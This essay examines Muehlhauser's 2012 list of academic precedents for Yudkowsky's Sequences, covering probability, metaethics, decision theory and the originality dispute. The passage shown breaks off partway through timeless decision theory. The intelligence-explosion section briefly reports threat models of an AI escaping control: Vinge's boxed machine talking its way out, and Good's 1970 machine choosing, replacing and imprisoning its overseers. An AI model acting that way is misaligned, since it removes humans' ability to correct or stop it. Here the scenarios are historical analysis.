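# Luke Muehlhauser's 2012 comparison of Yudkowsky's Sequences with academic work

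## The Sequences and the academic precedents Muehlhauser listed

The Sequences are a long series of blog posts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on artificial intelligence (AI). They are mainly about rationality, meaning how to form accurate beliefs and make good decisions, but they also cover physics, evolution, philosophy and AI. Yudkowsky wrote most of them between 2006 and 2009, often one a day, for the group blog Overcoming Bias. They later became the initial content of LessWrong, a community blog and forum, and a book edition followed. Yudkowsky, who had no formal education after high school, had co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to work on the risks of advanced AI. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute after its 2012 conference, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

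Luke Muehlhauser was executive director of the institute from 2011 to 2015. Before finding LessWrong, he wrote for years about cognitive biases, metaethics and probability on his own site, Common Sense Atheism. Muehlhauser (2015), in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, recalled being reluctant to give up a research position when the board asked him to become executive director.

*Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia* (Muehlhauser, 2012), posted to LessWrong in September 2012, lists academic works that match ideas in the Sequences. Muehlhauser suggested that readers might not know of the match because Yudkowsky cited little and preferred to work out much of philosophy for himself. He predicted that some readers would think common LessWrong views more parochial than they are, that some would think the Sequences more original than they are, and that anyone who wanted to read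 further on a topic would have trouble finding the related literature. He doubted, though, that Yudkowsky should have spent his time tracking down references, and made the list himself because he realised it would take him little effort.

A commenter asked Muehlhauser whether he had searched for precedents to some parts of the Sequences and failed to find them, which would have suggested which parts were original. He answered that he "didn't look very hard" and had picked from works he already knew. A topic's absence from the list is therefore very weak evidence that Yudkowsky was first, and nobody can use the list to estimate what share of the Sequences has a precedent. Several of the books came out after the Sequences because Muehlhauser wanted to send readers to current surveys, but he said that these mostly summarise results a decade old or older.

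Muehlhauser also conflated three ways a blog post can relate to an earlier publication. Yudkowsky may report work he has read, reach a conclusion similar to one in the literature by another route and perhaps with different content, or rediscover a published idea without having read it. Only reporting ordinarily calls for a citation. One commenter made much the same point, saying that Yudkowsky had cited his sources fairly well and that much of the list consisted of similar or independently invented ideas. Yudkowsky replied that the list overstated the overlap.

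### Textbook material

Muehlhauser sorted his references by how likely he thought readers were to have missed the connection, starting with the obvious cases. He named a standard textbook by Freeman and Herron for the posts on evolution, and one by Sakurai and Napolitano for much of the series on quantum physics. A commenter thought Sakurai was a poor choice because introductory quantum mechanics books are mostly about how particles behave under forces, and suggested a text for people who want to do quantum computing. Sixteen posts on errors of judgment, such as hindsight bias, anchoring and the halo effect, draw on the "heuristics and biases" research of Daniel Kahneman and others.

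Yudkowsky says that his post on truth follows the logician Alfred Tarski, and that his post on making beliefs "pay rent" in predictions follows the pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce. "Belief in belief", which means thinking it good to believe something without quite believing it, comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Two posts on causality describe the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who represents causes and effects as graphs. Another post argues that people are not purely selfish, a point the psychologist Daniel Batson argued more forcefully.

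Nearly all of this is reporting, but in the posts on probability Yudkowsky sometimes coined his own name for a result that any textbook on the subject implies. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, started from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches take care to appear virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too. Yudkowsky argued that this reasoning is a mathematical error as well as an injustice.

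Let H be a hypothesis and E a possible observation. H can be true together with E or true without it, so P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E). Rewriting each term with the definition of conditional probability gives

P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E)

The left side is the prior, the probability of H before checking for E. The right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, the probabilities of H after checking, each weighted by the chance of that result. Suppose P(E) = 0.4, P(H|E) = 0.6 and P(H|not E) = 0.1. Then P(H) = 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.3. There is a 0.4 chance of seeing E, which would raise the probability of H by 0.3, and a 0.6 chance of not seeing it, which would lower the probability by 0.2. The expected gain and expected loss are both 0.12.

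The witch-hunters were mistaken because if a good life raises the probability that a woman is a witch, a bad life has to lower it. Nobody can plan an inquiry that will, on average, make them more confident of a fixed claim. The sizes of the two shifts are also related. Someone might give a theory a probability of 0.9 and expect, with probability 0.95, a result that would raise this to 0.94. The equation then requires the probability to fall to 0.14 if the result does not appear.

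None of the mathematics was new in 2007. LessWrong's reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives two other names for the result, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations. *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites a 1983 paper by Goldstein for the equality of prior and expected posterior. A closely related idea in philosophy is Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, under which a person's present confidence in a claim should equal the confidence they expect to have later. That principle is more contested, since people can expect to change their minds for bad reasons, while Yudkowsky's equation covers only changes that come from conditioning on evidence. Yudkowsky added the name, the witch trials and the advice drawn from them. Muehlhauser's reference for this post was any textbook on Bayesian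 probability, which seems right.

### Similar conclusions in philosophy and psychology

Muehlhauser's next group contains cases where a reader could more easily miss the connection, and most of the matches are resemblances. Yudkowsky's posts on free will use material that philosophers of free will seldom discuss, such as Pearl's work on causality, but Muehlhauser classed their conclusion as standard compatibilism, the view that free will can exist even if earlier causes determine every event. The post on Newcomb's problem repeats an old argument. In that problem, a reliable predictor has filled one of two boxes according to its forecast of whether the chooser will take that box alone or both. Causal decision theory, which ranks acts by their causal effects, recommends taking both, and people who do so end up poorer. Opponents of the theory ask its defenders why they aren't rich if they are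 so smart, and the defenders ask what anyone can do if the world rewards irrationality. Muehlhauser pointed to the same exchange in a 1981 paper by the philosopher David Lewis.

Another match is the claim that human values are complex, so no single goal such as happiness captures what people care about. Yudkowsky described these values as the many fragments left behind by natural selection, while Muehlhauser cited neuroscience. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) describes some of that evidence. The brain seems to compute value through at least two systems, one driven by habit and one by a model of the consequences, and it adjusts the results to a shifting reference point. This evidence is different from Yudkowsky's support for the claim, but it shows that a person could reach a similar conclusion without the Sequences, as Muehlhauser said he had. When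 he first read about self-improving AI, he thought it would be disastrous by default, because metaethics and moral psychology had already convinced him that human values are very complex.

Muehlhauser also found precedents in work by Shafir and by Talbot for Yudkowsky's habit of "dissolving" philosophical questions. Yudkowsky asks what mental process makes something seem like a question, instead of answering it directly. He applied this method to ethics, and the comparison of his ethics with academic work is the most substantial in this part of the list.

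Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, began with a child tied to a railway track and a switch that stops the train. If it is right to flip the switch, it is also right to pull the string that flips it, and to press the button that pulls the string, so "should" passes backward from effects to causes. A simple planning machine could work this way, marking every situation that leads to the child living and then searching for an action with that mark. For that machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". For a human being, it stands for a vastly longer computation, which includes questions such as whether everyone survived, whether people are happy and whether they control their own lives, as well as any arguments that would sway the speaker on hearing them. People use this computation all the time, but nobody can write it out in full.

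On this view, the word "right" always refers to that one computation. Yudkowsky imagined a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he took it, he might kill, but killing would still not be right, because "right" never meant "whatever I happen to want". Moral judgments can therefore be true or false without any extra moral ingredient in the physical world. He compared them to remainders in arithmetic. Seventeen objects leave a remainder of two when divided by five, even though none of the objects is labelled with that fact.

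Yudkowsky used the same idea against G. E. Moore's open question argument. Moore argued that goodness can't be a natural property, because for any such property one can still sensibly ask whether things that have it are good. Yudkowsky replied that "right" and "that big function" refer to the same computation, so asking why the function is right amounts to asking why A equals A. He said people don't notice this because nobody can spell the computation out.

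Muehlhauser wrote that this theory has much in common with those of Frank Jackson and Peter Railton. Jackson starts from folk morality, the opinions ordinary people share about which acts are right and how moral terms relate to each other and to motivation. Enough critical discussion would refine these opinions into a mature folk morality. "Right" then refers to whatever property fills the role that mature folk morality gives to rightness, and Jackson argues that this property must in principle be describable in non-moral terms. In Railton's theory, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Moral rightness is, roughly, what would be rational from a social point of view that counted everyone's interests equally.

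All three philosophers hold that some moral claims are true and that natural facts make them true. All three also allow that people may be wrong about morality now, because they tie moral truth to an improved version of present opinion or desire. Their theories still differ considerably. Jackson fixes the meaning of "right" through a theory that speakers share, while Yudkowsky fixes it through the speaker's own values and then hopes that human beings are alike enough to converge. Railton's account of a person's good also differs from Yudkowsky's in that a pill that changed what the fully informed person would want could change what is good for him. Muehlhauser later admitted that he found Yudkowsky's metaethics hard to interpret and was not sure he understood all of it, so his comparison is best read as a sketch.

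He added that Yudkowsky must face some of the same criticism as Jackson and Railton, and cited Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) as an example. Sobel argued that defining a person's well-being by what they would prefer if fully informed is unworkable. One objection is that there would be "too many voices". A person's outlook changes over time, so her informed self at twenty may rank possible lives differently from her informed self at sixty, and the theory needs a single ranking. Other objections concern how an informed self could take in what every possible life would be like.

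These objections apply directly to Railton, who bases morality on an account of this kind. They apply less directly to Jackson, because a refined folk theory is not an informed adviser. They apply to Yudkowsky because his account includes the arguments that would sway him, and hearing those arguments in a different order might lead him to different conclusions. He acknowledged the difficulty by saying that present values approximate an ideal morality to whatever extent the extrapolation is coherent. Muehlhauser returned to the problem in a LessWrong post, *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, about Yudkowsky's related proposal to build an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. As a commenter there pointed out, theories like Railton's are meant to explain what the good is, whereas the AI proposal needs only a workable approximation to it. Such an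 approximation can tolerate some disagreement among the voices more easily than a theory of what "right" means can.

### Work Yudkowsky had probably not read

Muehlhauser sorted his last group by what Yudkowsky had read when he wrote, rather than by what a reader might miss. This group includes the claim that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had already found timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for problems like Newcomb's. Muehlhauser also wrote that Yudkowsky's long essay on what makes an explanation technical covers much of the same ground as Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probability to study belief. As Muehlhauser remembered it, nobody on LessWrong had mentioned that field until he did.

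The longest entry, on machine ethics and the intelligence explosion, does not fit the heading well, because it begins with works that Yudkowsky had cited. In an intelligence explosion, a machine good at designing machines designs a better one, which designs a better one still. Three of the cited works are a 1947 story by Jack Williamson, a 1965 paper by the statistician I. J. Good and a 1993 essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In Williamson's story, robots under orders to serve people and guard them from harm end up running every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, and argued that an explosion would follow because designing machines is one such activity. Vinge argued that locking up a superhuman machine would not work, because a machine that thought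 a million times faster than its guards would eventually talk its way out.

The idea predates the 1965 paper by Good that made it famous, though *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on the dangers of AI, credits that paper. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline he had compiled some months before the list, Muehlhauser (2012) quoted a 1959 lecture by Good. In it, Good already used the word "explosion" and said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Ten years before the lecture, John von Neumann had spoken of a threshold of complexity above which machines that build machines could set off an explosive process.

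Commenters under Muehlhauser's list disagreed about how much of Yudkowsky's position Good's argument covers. One thought Good's explosion was a consequence of broad technical progress, whereas Yudkowsky believed that the right program on an ordinary personal computer from 2000 might be enough. Another thought nearly everyone involved agreed that software and hardware would improve each other. Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote alongside Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, expected an intelligence explosion but a much slower one. His view is some evidence for the first commenter, since it shows that a person can accept Good's argument without accepting the speed Yudkowsky expected.

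Muehlhauser then named four authors whom Yudkowsky had not cited but had probably read: Marvin Minsky, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Nick Bostrom and Hans Moravec. Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had warned in 1984 that anyone who lets a powerful servant choose how to achieve a goal risks finding out too late that it has misunderstood the goal. Yudkowsky's posts report these writers' work without acknowledgment if he took points from them, but not if he had forgotten their work or never read it. Muehlhauser said only that Yudkowsky had probably read them, which doesn't establish which is true.

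The works that Yudkowsky probably had not read date from 1966 to 2000. In 1966 Cade predicted an arms race in which nations that built superhuman machines would have to give them all available information to get good decisions, and would thereby hand over control. Nations led by such machines would outdo the rest until a single authority ruled the Earth. In 1974 Julius Lukasiewicz doubted that a merely intelligent man could predict what an ultraintelligent device would do. Roger Clarke examined Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics in the early 1990s. In 1999 David Sobel asked whether the desires of rational agents converge, an important question for anyone who wants a machine to act on humanity's improved wishes.

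Good's 1970 paper comes closest to Yudkowsky's work. People had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch. Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, choose older men who did not fear for their jobs, replace them with robots, and have its opponents ridiculed and later imprisoned. He therefore concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation". Muehlhauser's timeline links this passage to a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky.

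If Yudkowsky had never seen Good's 1970 paper, he rediscovered its argument, but he already knew Good's 1965 paper. Good himself had taken only five years to get from the earlier paper to that argument.

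## What counts as original: Muehlhauser's view and Yudkowsky's

In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser wrote that there was "much original content" in the Sequences, and after Yudkowsky objected to the post, he added that most of their content is probably original. But he gave no examples, and he opened the post by describing a "close agreement" between the Sequences and earlier academic work. It isn't obvious how the Sequences could be mostly original and also agree closely with earlier work.

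### Muehlhauser's index of original work

On 29 October 2012, about six weeks after the list of precedents, Muehlhauser posted an index of original research on LessWrong. He kept adding to it until at least January 2014. He wrote that hundreds of LessWrong posts summarise or repackage published work, and his one clear rule was to leave out posts that did only that. He admitted that "significant" and "original" are fuzzy terms and that his other choices would be subjective.

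Other people wrote most of the posts in the index, but it includes Yudkowsky's work on free will, metaethics, fun theory, Pascal's mugging and timeless decision theory. Fun theory is the study of what would make life enjoyable and worth living in a much better future. Muehlhauser called it a new subfield of ethics but did not mention searching for earlier work on it.

There is better evidence of Yudkowsky's originality in the case of Pascal's mugging. In this problem, a stranger demands a small sum and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the stranger can always name a number so large that a person who maximises expected value seems obliged to pay. Yudkowsky described the problem on the blog before the philosopher Nick Bostrom published it in the academic literature in 2009.

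Free will and metaethics appear both in the list of precedents and in the index of original work. For free will, this is consistent. Muehlhauser wrote in the list that Yudkowsky's conclusion is standard compatibilism, and in the index he credited Yudkowsky with a "particular compatibilist-style solution". Both can be true if a writer reaches an old conclusion by a new route. Muehlhauser clearly thought a new route was enough, because he also indexed a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong that gives a new picture proof of a known result. (The result is that if some procedure always finds a bargain that can't be improved for one person without hurting the other, then lying about one's preferences will sometimes pay.)

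Metaethics is harder to count as original. Muehlhauser had found precedents for dozens of the intermediate steps and for much of the resulting theory, so mainly the combination and the exact form were new. Timeless decision theory is even harder to count, since he had written that Spohn discovered it first. It could stay in the index only because his rule excluded summaries but not independent rediscoveries.

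Muehlhauser's standard also depended on what people around LessWrong already knew. His index included a history he had written of thinking about AI risk, and he identified its original part as the descriptions of works this community had not known about, such as Good's 1970 paper. He therefore counted finding precedents as original research, which is reasonable for a historian. But an idea's inclusion in the index doesn't prove that nobody had published it before.

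Most readers couldn't have checked either. A commenter pointed out that LessWrong and academic writers often use different jargon, so only an expert in both could tell what was new. The same commenter nominated Yudkowsky's posts on free will, reductionism, dissolving questions and "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Of these, only the free will posts are now in the index, and Muehlhauser didn't explain why.

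### Whether a similar conclusion is a precedent

After reading the list of precedents, a long-time LessWrong member tweeted that the Sequences were "mostly not original". Yudkowsky objected that this was false, and as wrong as the view Muehlhauser wanted to correct, but in the opposite direction.

Yudkowsky said that his posts on evolution, cognitive biases and most of quantum mechanics were unoriginal, and that they didn't look original either, because he had cited or quoted the sources. He also agreed with part of Muehlhauser's purpose. He wrote that people who introduce others to LessWrong should mention the psychologists and should not talk as if he had invented scope insensitivity, the tendency to care about as much about a few victims as about a great many.

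Yudkowsky's complaint was about philosophy, where people have defended such varied views that a determined searcher can find a conclusion resembling almost anything. Leibniz, for instance, held that the world consists of simple mind-like substances and that time is not fundamental. Someone could say that he anticipated timeless quantum mechanics, which does physics without a basic time variable, but he did so only in a very weak sense. Yudkowsky argued that most of the substance of a philosophical work lies in its motivations, its arguments, the exact form of its conclusions and what the author does with them. If those differ, a similar conclusion doesn't show that he was reporting someone's work without credit or redoing it. It also doesn't show that he agreed with academia as a whole, since the philosophers Muehlhauser named may be isolated within it.

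Yudkowsky then applied the argument to his own work. He said that if someone in the future read the Sequences as charitably as Muehlhauser had read the academics, that person would conclude that Yudkowsky had invented much of the epistemology and decision theory of later decades. Yudkowsky said that this would be wrong too, and that he hoped somebody would argue against it.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was dissolving philosophical questions. He wrote that saying philosophical intuitions arise in the brain does not dissolve any particular confused question. He accepted one real match, Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*, which uses the method in detail. He also acknowledged the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter as an informal forerunner of timeless decision theory.

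At least one of Muehlhauser's matches was wrong. He had at first connected Yudkowsky's ideas about cooperation between AI systems to academic work on "program equilibrium", in which each player in a game submits a program that can read the other players' programs. A commenter replied that this work was much closer to the approach of a different LessWrong contributor, who had developed it partly because he was dissatisfied with Yudkowsky's. Muehlhauser thanked the commenter and corrected the post. He had made the mistake Yudkowsky was describing, taking two ideas about cooperating programs for the same idea because he knew both only in outline.

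Metaethics is a harder example for Yudkowsky. He doubted that Muehlhauser understood his theory, but he also thought his own explanation had failed, and he knew of no academic text that made the same points. Outsiders therefore have little way to confirm that the theory differs from Jackson's and Railton's as much as Yudkowsky believed.

His test is also too strict for some purposes. Few philosophers share their motives, arguments and exact conclusions with anyone, so nearly all of them would count as original. The test is sensible for judging plagiarism but poor for deciding what a reader ought to know about. Sobel's "too many voices" objection, for example, bears on Yudkowsky's theory as well as Railton's, and a reader who has never heard of Railton is likely to miss it. Hardly any objection to Leibniz's substances, by contrast, would trouble a physicist. Asking whether objections to the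 older theory also apply to the newer one distinguishes closely related theories from those that are similar by chance, and by that standard the match with Railton is worth listing.

Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky was attacking a claim that was not in the post, namely that the motivations, arguments and exact conclusions were mostly the same. He quoted his own wording, that the evolution posts "mostly" cover textbook material and that "much of" the quantum physics is in textbooks. He was right about those entries, but he did not quote his opening claim of "close agreement", which covered the Sequences as a whole and had no such qualification.

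Yudkowsky had also complained that several of the cited works were later than the Sequences. He wrote that one might as well say, falsely, that academia was agreeing with him. Muehlhauser replied case by case. The textbooks mostly summarised older results, Batson's 2011 book on altruism collected a career's work, nearly all of it published before the Sequences, and Spohn's 2012 paper updated earlier ones. Only Talbot's 2009 work on philosophical intuitions was almost wholly new, and Muehlhauser had cited it alongside a 1998 work by Shafir on the same topic. This answers the complaint about dates, because there is older work to support each late citation, but it has no bearing on how closely the academic work matches the Sequences.

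Once they had explained their positions, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagreed less about philosophy than the tone of their exchange suggests. The Sequences have little originality if that means new conclusions, but a good deal more if it means new arguments, as Yudkowsky held and as Muehlhauser's index assumes. One commenter observed that most of Yudkowsky's philosophical conclusions can be predicted by going through a survey of professional philosophers and picking the answers that best fit Daniel Dennett's style of naturalism, on which everything, including the mind, is part of the natural world. Newcomb's problem was an exception, since Yudkowsky takes only one box.

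A third possibility is that the originality lies in the synthesis, which Muehlhauser clearly valued. He reminded Yudkowsky that he had once named the Sequences as the one book he would save if all other human writing were about to be destroyed. He also said that nobody could get what the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, was doing from Feynman and Kahneman alone, or get Yudkowsky's work on safe AI from Good and Minsky alone. A list of separate precedents will miss this kind of originality, because it traces each piece of the work to its own source. Another comment made the point with Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, a long book on the decline of violence. That book rests on other people's research, so by a strict standard it too is "mostly not original", and it is hard to think of a book of its kind that would pass.

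### How readers took the list

Yudkowsky said he had yet to meet anyone who overrated the originality of the Sequences. Muehlhauser replied that overrating it was the usual reaction he encountered. He pointed to a commenter on the post who had suggested that two ideas were Yudkowsky's own, the intelligence explosion and Friendly AI (AI designed to benefit people). Other commenters credited the intelligence explosion to Good and to science fiction, and said that Yudkowsky himself credited Bostrom with Friendly AI.

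Muehlhauser added that he almost never met people who knew of Jackson's and Railton's counterparts to Yudkowsky's ethics unless they had studied metaethics. When he told one acquaintance why he had expected an intelligence explosion to go badly, she seemed surprised and asked whether he had been reading the moral psychologist Joshua Greene. He told her that Greene was one of many researchers whose work suggested the same conclusion.

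Much of this evidence is weaker than he made it sound. A person who has never heard of Railton may have no opinion about whether Yudkowsky was first. But some readers did think the ideas were Yudkowsky's, though he had not met any. One LessWrong commenter, who thought the writing amateurish, was dismayed that ideas he had taken for Yudkowsky's were secondhand. Another told Yudkowsky that it was very easy to come away from the Sequences believing that he regarded the philosophy as his own, and asked what was so wrong with being thought of as a "very high-end popularizer". These comments show that the mistake occurred, but nobody tried to find out how common it was.

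Yudkowsky was more worried about the opposite mistake, and he took the tweet as proof that the list would cause it. The person who wrote it turned out to admire the Sequences. He said he had wanted to encourage his friends to read them, because people imagined a million-word work of revelation when a very large part was popular science. He thought a great deal of the material was original and valuable, but less than half. Others warned him that many people would read "not original" as an accusation of plagiarism. He answered that he had hoped they would follow the link and come away with a better opinion.

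The tweet is therefore poor evidence that the list misled the man who wrote the tweet, since he had his own view of the Sequences and stood by it. His friends were more likely to get the wrong idea, because they had only the tweet to judge by. A comment from someone who had never read the Sequences is better evidence. He said that the list made him much less likely to read them, and he now expected them to repeat a literature that was already better organised elsewhere. He did not think Yudkowsky was a plagiarist, but he thought a little less of the Singularity Institute and was a little less likely to donate to it. He partly blamed the comments, including Yudkowsky's own, which he found arrogant.

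Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also disagreed about who was to blame for such reactions. Muehlhauser asked whether Yudkowsky was reading his post with a browser script that deleted all the qualifying words. Yudkowsky replied that every reader has such a script. He thought Muehlhauser was judging the post by how people ought to read it, when its actual effects were easy to foresee and a few qualifying words could not prevent them.

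Muehlhauser answered that some readers will misunderstand almost anything read by more than a hundred people, and that a writer has to trade clarity against readability and other aims. He had seen one tweet that misread the post and several comments from readers who understood what he meant. He conceded that he probably underestimated how much the post was misread, because his intentions were so clear to him. He also suggested that Yudkowsky overestimated it, because the misreading belittled years of work that Yudkowsky was justly proud of.

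The most persuasive criticism came from a commenter who approved of the project but said that Muehlhauser, in correcting one false impression, had taken too little care to avoid creating another. Muehlhauser could have named some original parts of the Sequences and asked Yudkowsky to check the descriptions before he posted them. The impression mattered because donors to the Singularity Institute might use the Sequences to judge Yudkowsky's ability as a philosopher. Muehlhauser agreed that he could have spent a paragraph on originality. He said that Yudkowsky usually didn't comment on drafts until Muehlhauser gave up waiting and posted them. The two had since agreed that Yudkowsky could respond before publication whenever he seemed likely to disagree.

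An author can't answer for every misreading, but this one was easy to foresee, and the edit to prevent it took only one line. But Yudkowsky's principle applies to him too. If writers are responsible for what readers will predictably conclude, a writer who presents a long series of philosophical arguments with few references is partly responsible when readers assume that he thought of them all. For donors, at least, the mistake would do less harm than it seems to, because someone who works out a published argument without having read it shows much the same ability as the first person to do so.

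Yudkowsky also doubted that the list would get anyone to read the academic work, because readers would assume they had already learned its contents from LessWrong. He would have preferred to recommend books written in the same spirit with different content. The comments favour Muehlhauser on this point. One reader went straight to Spohn's papers and planned to read more, and another said Muehlhauser's references had been "absurdly useful" for research. Muehlhauser could also cite a result that Yudkowsky had praised as original. Its author said the idea came together after he read a paper on logical uncertainty (uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not worked out). He had found the paper through an earlier post of Muehlhauser's.

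Nobody in the discussion measured how much of the Sequences is new. A commenter who urged the sceptical reader to try them said Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser could argue over whether 30% or 60% of the material was new, but both numbers were only illustrative. Muehlhauser replied that he and Yudkowsky seemed to have about the same estimate. Any measurement would depend on whether one counted posts, arguments or conclusions.

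The commenter mainly argued that how much of the Sequences is original hardly matters to someone deciding whether to read them. The rest of the material was scattered over a few hundred difficult books in several disciplines, which the reader was never going to work through. The commenter had degrees in philosophy and psychology and had still found the Sequences exciting. If the ideas were new to the reader, the commenter said, it would not matter even if Yudkowsky had copied them from Wikipedia. The sceptic agreed to read at least some of the Sequences.

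## Whether Wolfgang Spohn had already found timeless decision theory

Muehlhauser's boldest claim in *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia* was that Wolfgang Spohn, a philosopher at the University of Konstanz in Germany, had "previously discovered" the algorithm of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) as a variant of causal decision theory (CDT). He saw three similarities. Both theories draw the problem as a graph of causes and effects with a node for the process by which the agent decides, both cut that node off from its own causes, and both choose by comparing the expected utility of the node's possible values. Muehlhauser acknowledged that the theories otherwise differ a lot in motivation and development. His claim is easier to test than a resemblance between two theories of ethics, because Spohn and Yudkowsky both published their proposals in detail.

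### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the usual version, the player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the player to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

Let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. According to CDT, nothing the player does now can affect q. Taking one box is therefore worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever the prediction was.

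The result is very different if the player treats his choice as linked to the prediction. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time.

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

The predictor doesn't have to be very good. Taking one box has the higher average payoff as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how welcome the news of having done them would be, uses these averages and takes one box. But it seems to go wrong in an example from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010), in which a gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, 8% of chewers and 11% of non-chewers do. Chewing gum lowers the risk of death in both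 groups, but it is bad news because most chewers have the gene. Evidential decision theory therefore seems to tell people to avoid gum, even though avoiding it would not protect them from abscesses. Spohn and Yudkowsky both wanted a theory that takes one box without making this mistake.

### Spohn's decision node

Spohn had been an ardent two-boxer since 1976, when he developed his own version of CDT. He used to give the two-boxers' usual answer, that the world in question rewards irrationality, but decades later he found it self-pitying and wrong. He presented his new view at a conference in April 2003 and published an account of it the same year. He worked it out more fully in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (Spohn 2012).

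He started from an ordinary decision graph, in which an arrow means that one thing causes another:

act → money ← prediction

Such a graph leaves out the causes of the act, and the act is assumed to be probabilistically independent of everything it does not influence. The act does not influence the prediction here, so the predictor's record does not enter the calculation and the player takes both boxes.

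Spohn then added a node for the decision, separate from the node for the act. It represents the whole state of mind, including beliefs and desires, that ends in an intention to act. He called a graph with such a node "reflexive" because an agent who uses it is thinking about the causes of his own acts.

The philosopher Ellery Eells had already made this move in 1982, as Spohn acknowledged. Eells reasoned that if the act does not cause the prediction and the prediction does not cause the act, something else must cause both. He drew an unknown factor that influences the prediction and the decision:

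prediction ← unknown factor → decision → act

This still leads the agent to take both boxes. He knows his own decision, so the unknown factor gives him no further information about what he will do. In causal-graph terms, the decision "screens off" the factor from the act, so the act no longer gives him any information about the prediction.

Spohn's suggestion, which he called "shamefully simple", was that the decision itself is the common cause:

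prediction ← decision → act

If deciding to take one box also leads the predictor to fill it, a causal decision theorist should decide to take one box, and all the causal arrows still run forward in time.

The remaining step was to get back to a graph without the decision node, since that is the kind CDT normally uses. Removing a common cause leaves its two effects connected, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between act and prediction. If the arrow ran from prediction to act, it would disappear, because CDT deletes all arrows into an act when it evaluates the act. Spohn therefore stipulated that it runs from act to prediction:

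act → prediction → money

Spohn described the arrow that looks like backward causation as a "shadow arrow" that records only the common cause. The act still has its own arrow to the money. Applying the ordinary rule of maximising expected utility to this graph gives the $990,000 and $11,000 above.

Spohn used two hypothetical cases about smoking to show that he had not simply become an evidential decision theorist. In the first, a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, so a person who wants to smoke should go ahead. In the second, the desire itself causes cancer by some route other than smoking, so a rational person should not even have the desire. On his view, a correlation matters only when the agent's own decision produces it.

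He thought the case for this was clearest in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers someone $10,000 for intending, by midnight, to drink a toxin the next day that will make him ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks the intention, and he gets the money whether or not he later drinks. By the next day he has no reason left to drink, so it seems he can't honestly intend to. Spohn replied that being decided includes refusing to reconsider. Someone who decides in this sense before midnight gets the money and then drinks the toxin.

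In the toxin puzzle the scientist explicitly asks for an early decision, whereas the player in Newcomb's problem seems to start deliberating only when he is standing in front of the boxes. The prediction has already been made by then, so a decision made at that point can't have caused it. Spohn answered that a rational player may have been committed to one box all along and only discovers this by deliberating. He compared this commitment to people's belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which they hold without ever having considered the question. He admitted that his answer sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account, but insisted that the account had no other weak part.

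It is a serious weakness, because Spohn's argument for taking one box depends mostly on the early decision. As Yudkowsky pointed out, under every decision theory a player who can bind himself to one box before the prediction should do so. The dispute is about a player who has not bound himself. Spohn's argument applies to this player only if we assume he had a commitment he did not know about. If he really was undecided when the predictor filled the boxes, Spohn's own graphs imply that he should take both.

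### Yudkowsky's node for a computation

Yudkowsky introduced his node with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication. He has heard that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168 and gives each a probability of 0.5. No signal can pass between the calculators in time, yet he is sure they will show the same number.

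Once the observer knows the complete starting state of both machines, an ordinary causal graph treats their displays as independent. It therefore gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 that both show 669,186, when the correct probability is 0.5. Yudkowsky corrected the graph by adding a node for the answer to 678 × 987, with an arrow to each display. The node represents uncertainty about what follows from facts the observer already has, and he warned against thinking that the number physically acts on the world.

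An agent's decision can be the output of a computation too. Yudkowsky imagined Andy, a human mind running on a computer. The experimenters copy Andy at 7 a.m., put the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fill the opaque box only if the copy takes that box alone. At 8 a.m. Andy himself chooses:

copy's choice ← output of Andy's computation → Andy's choice

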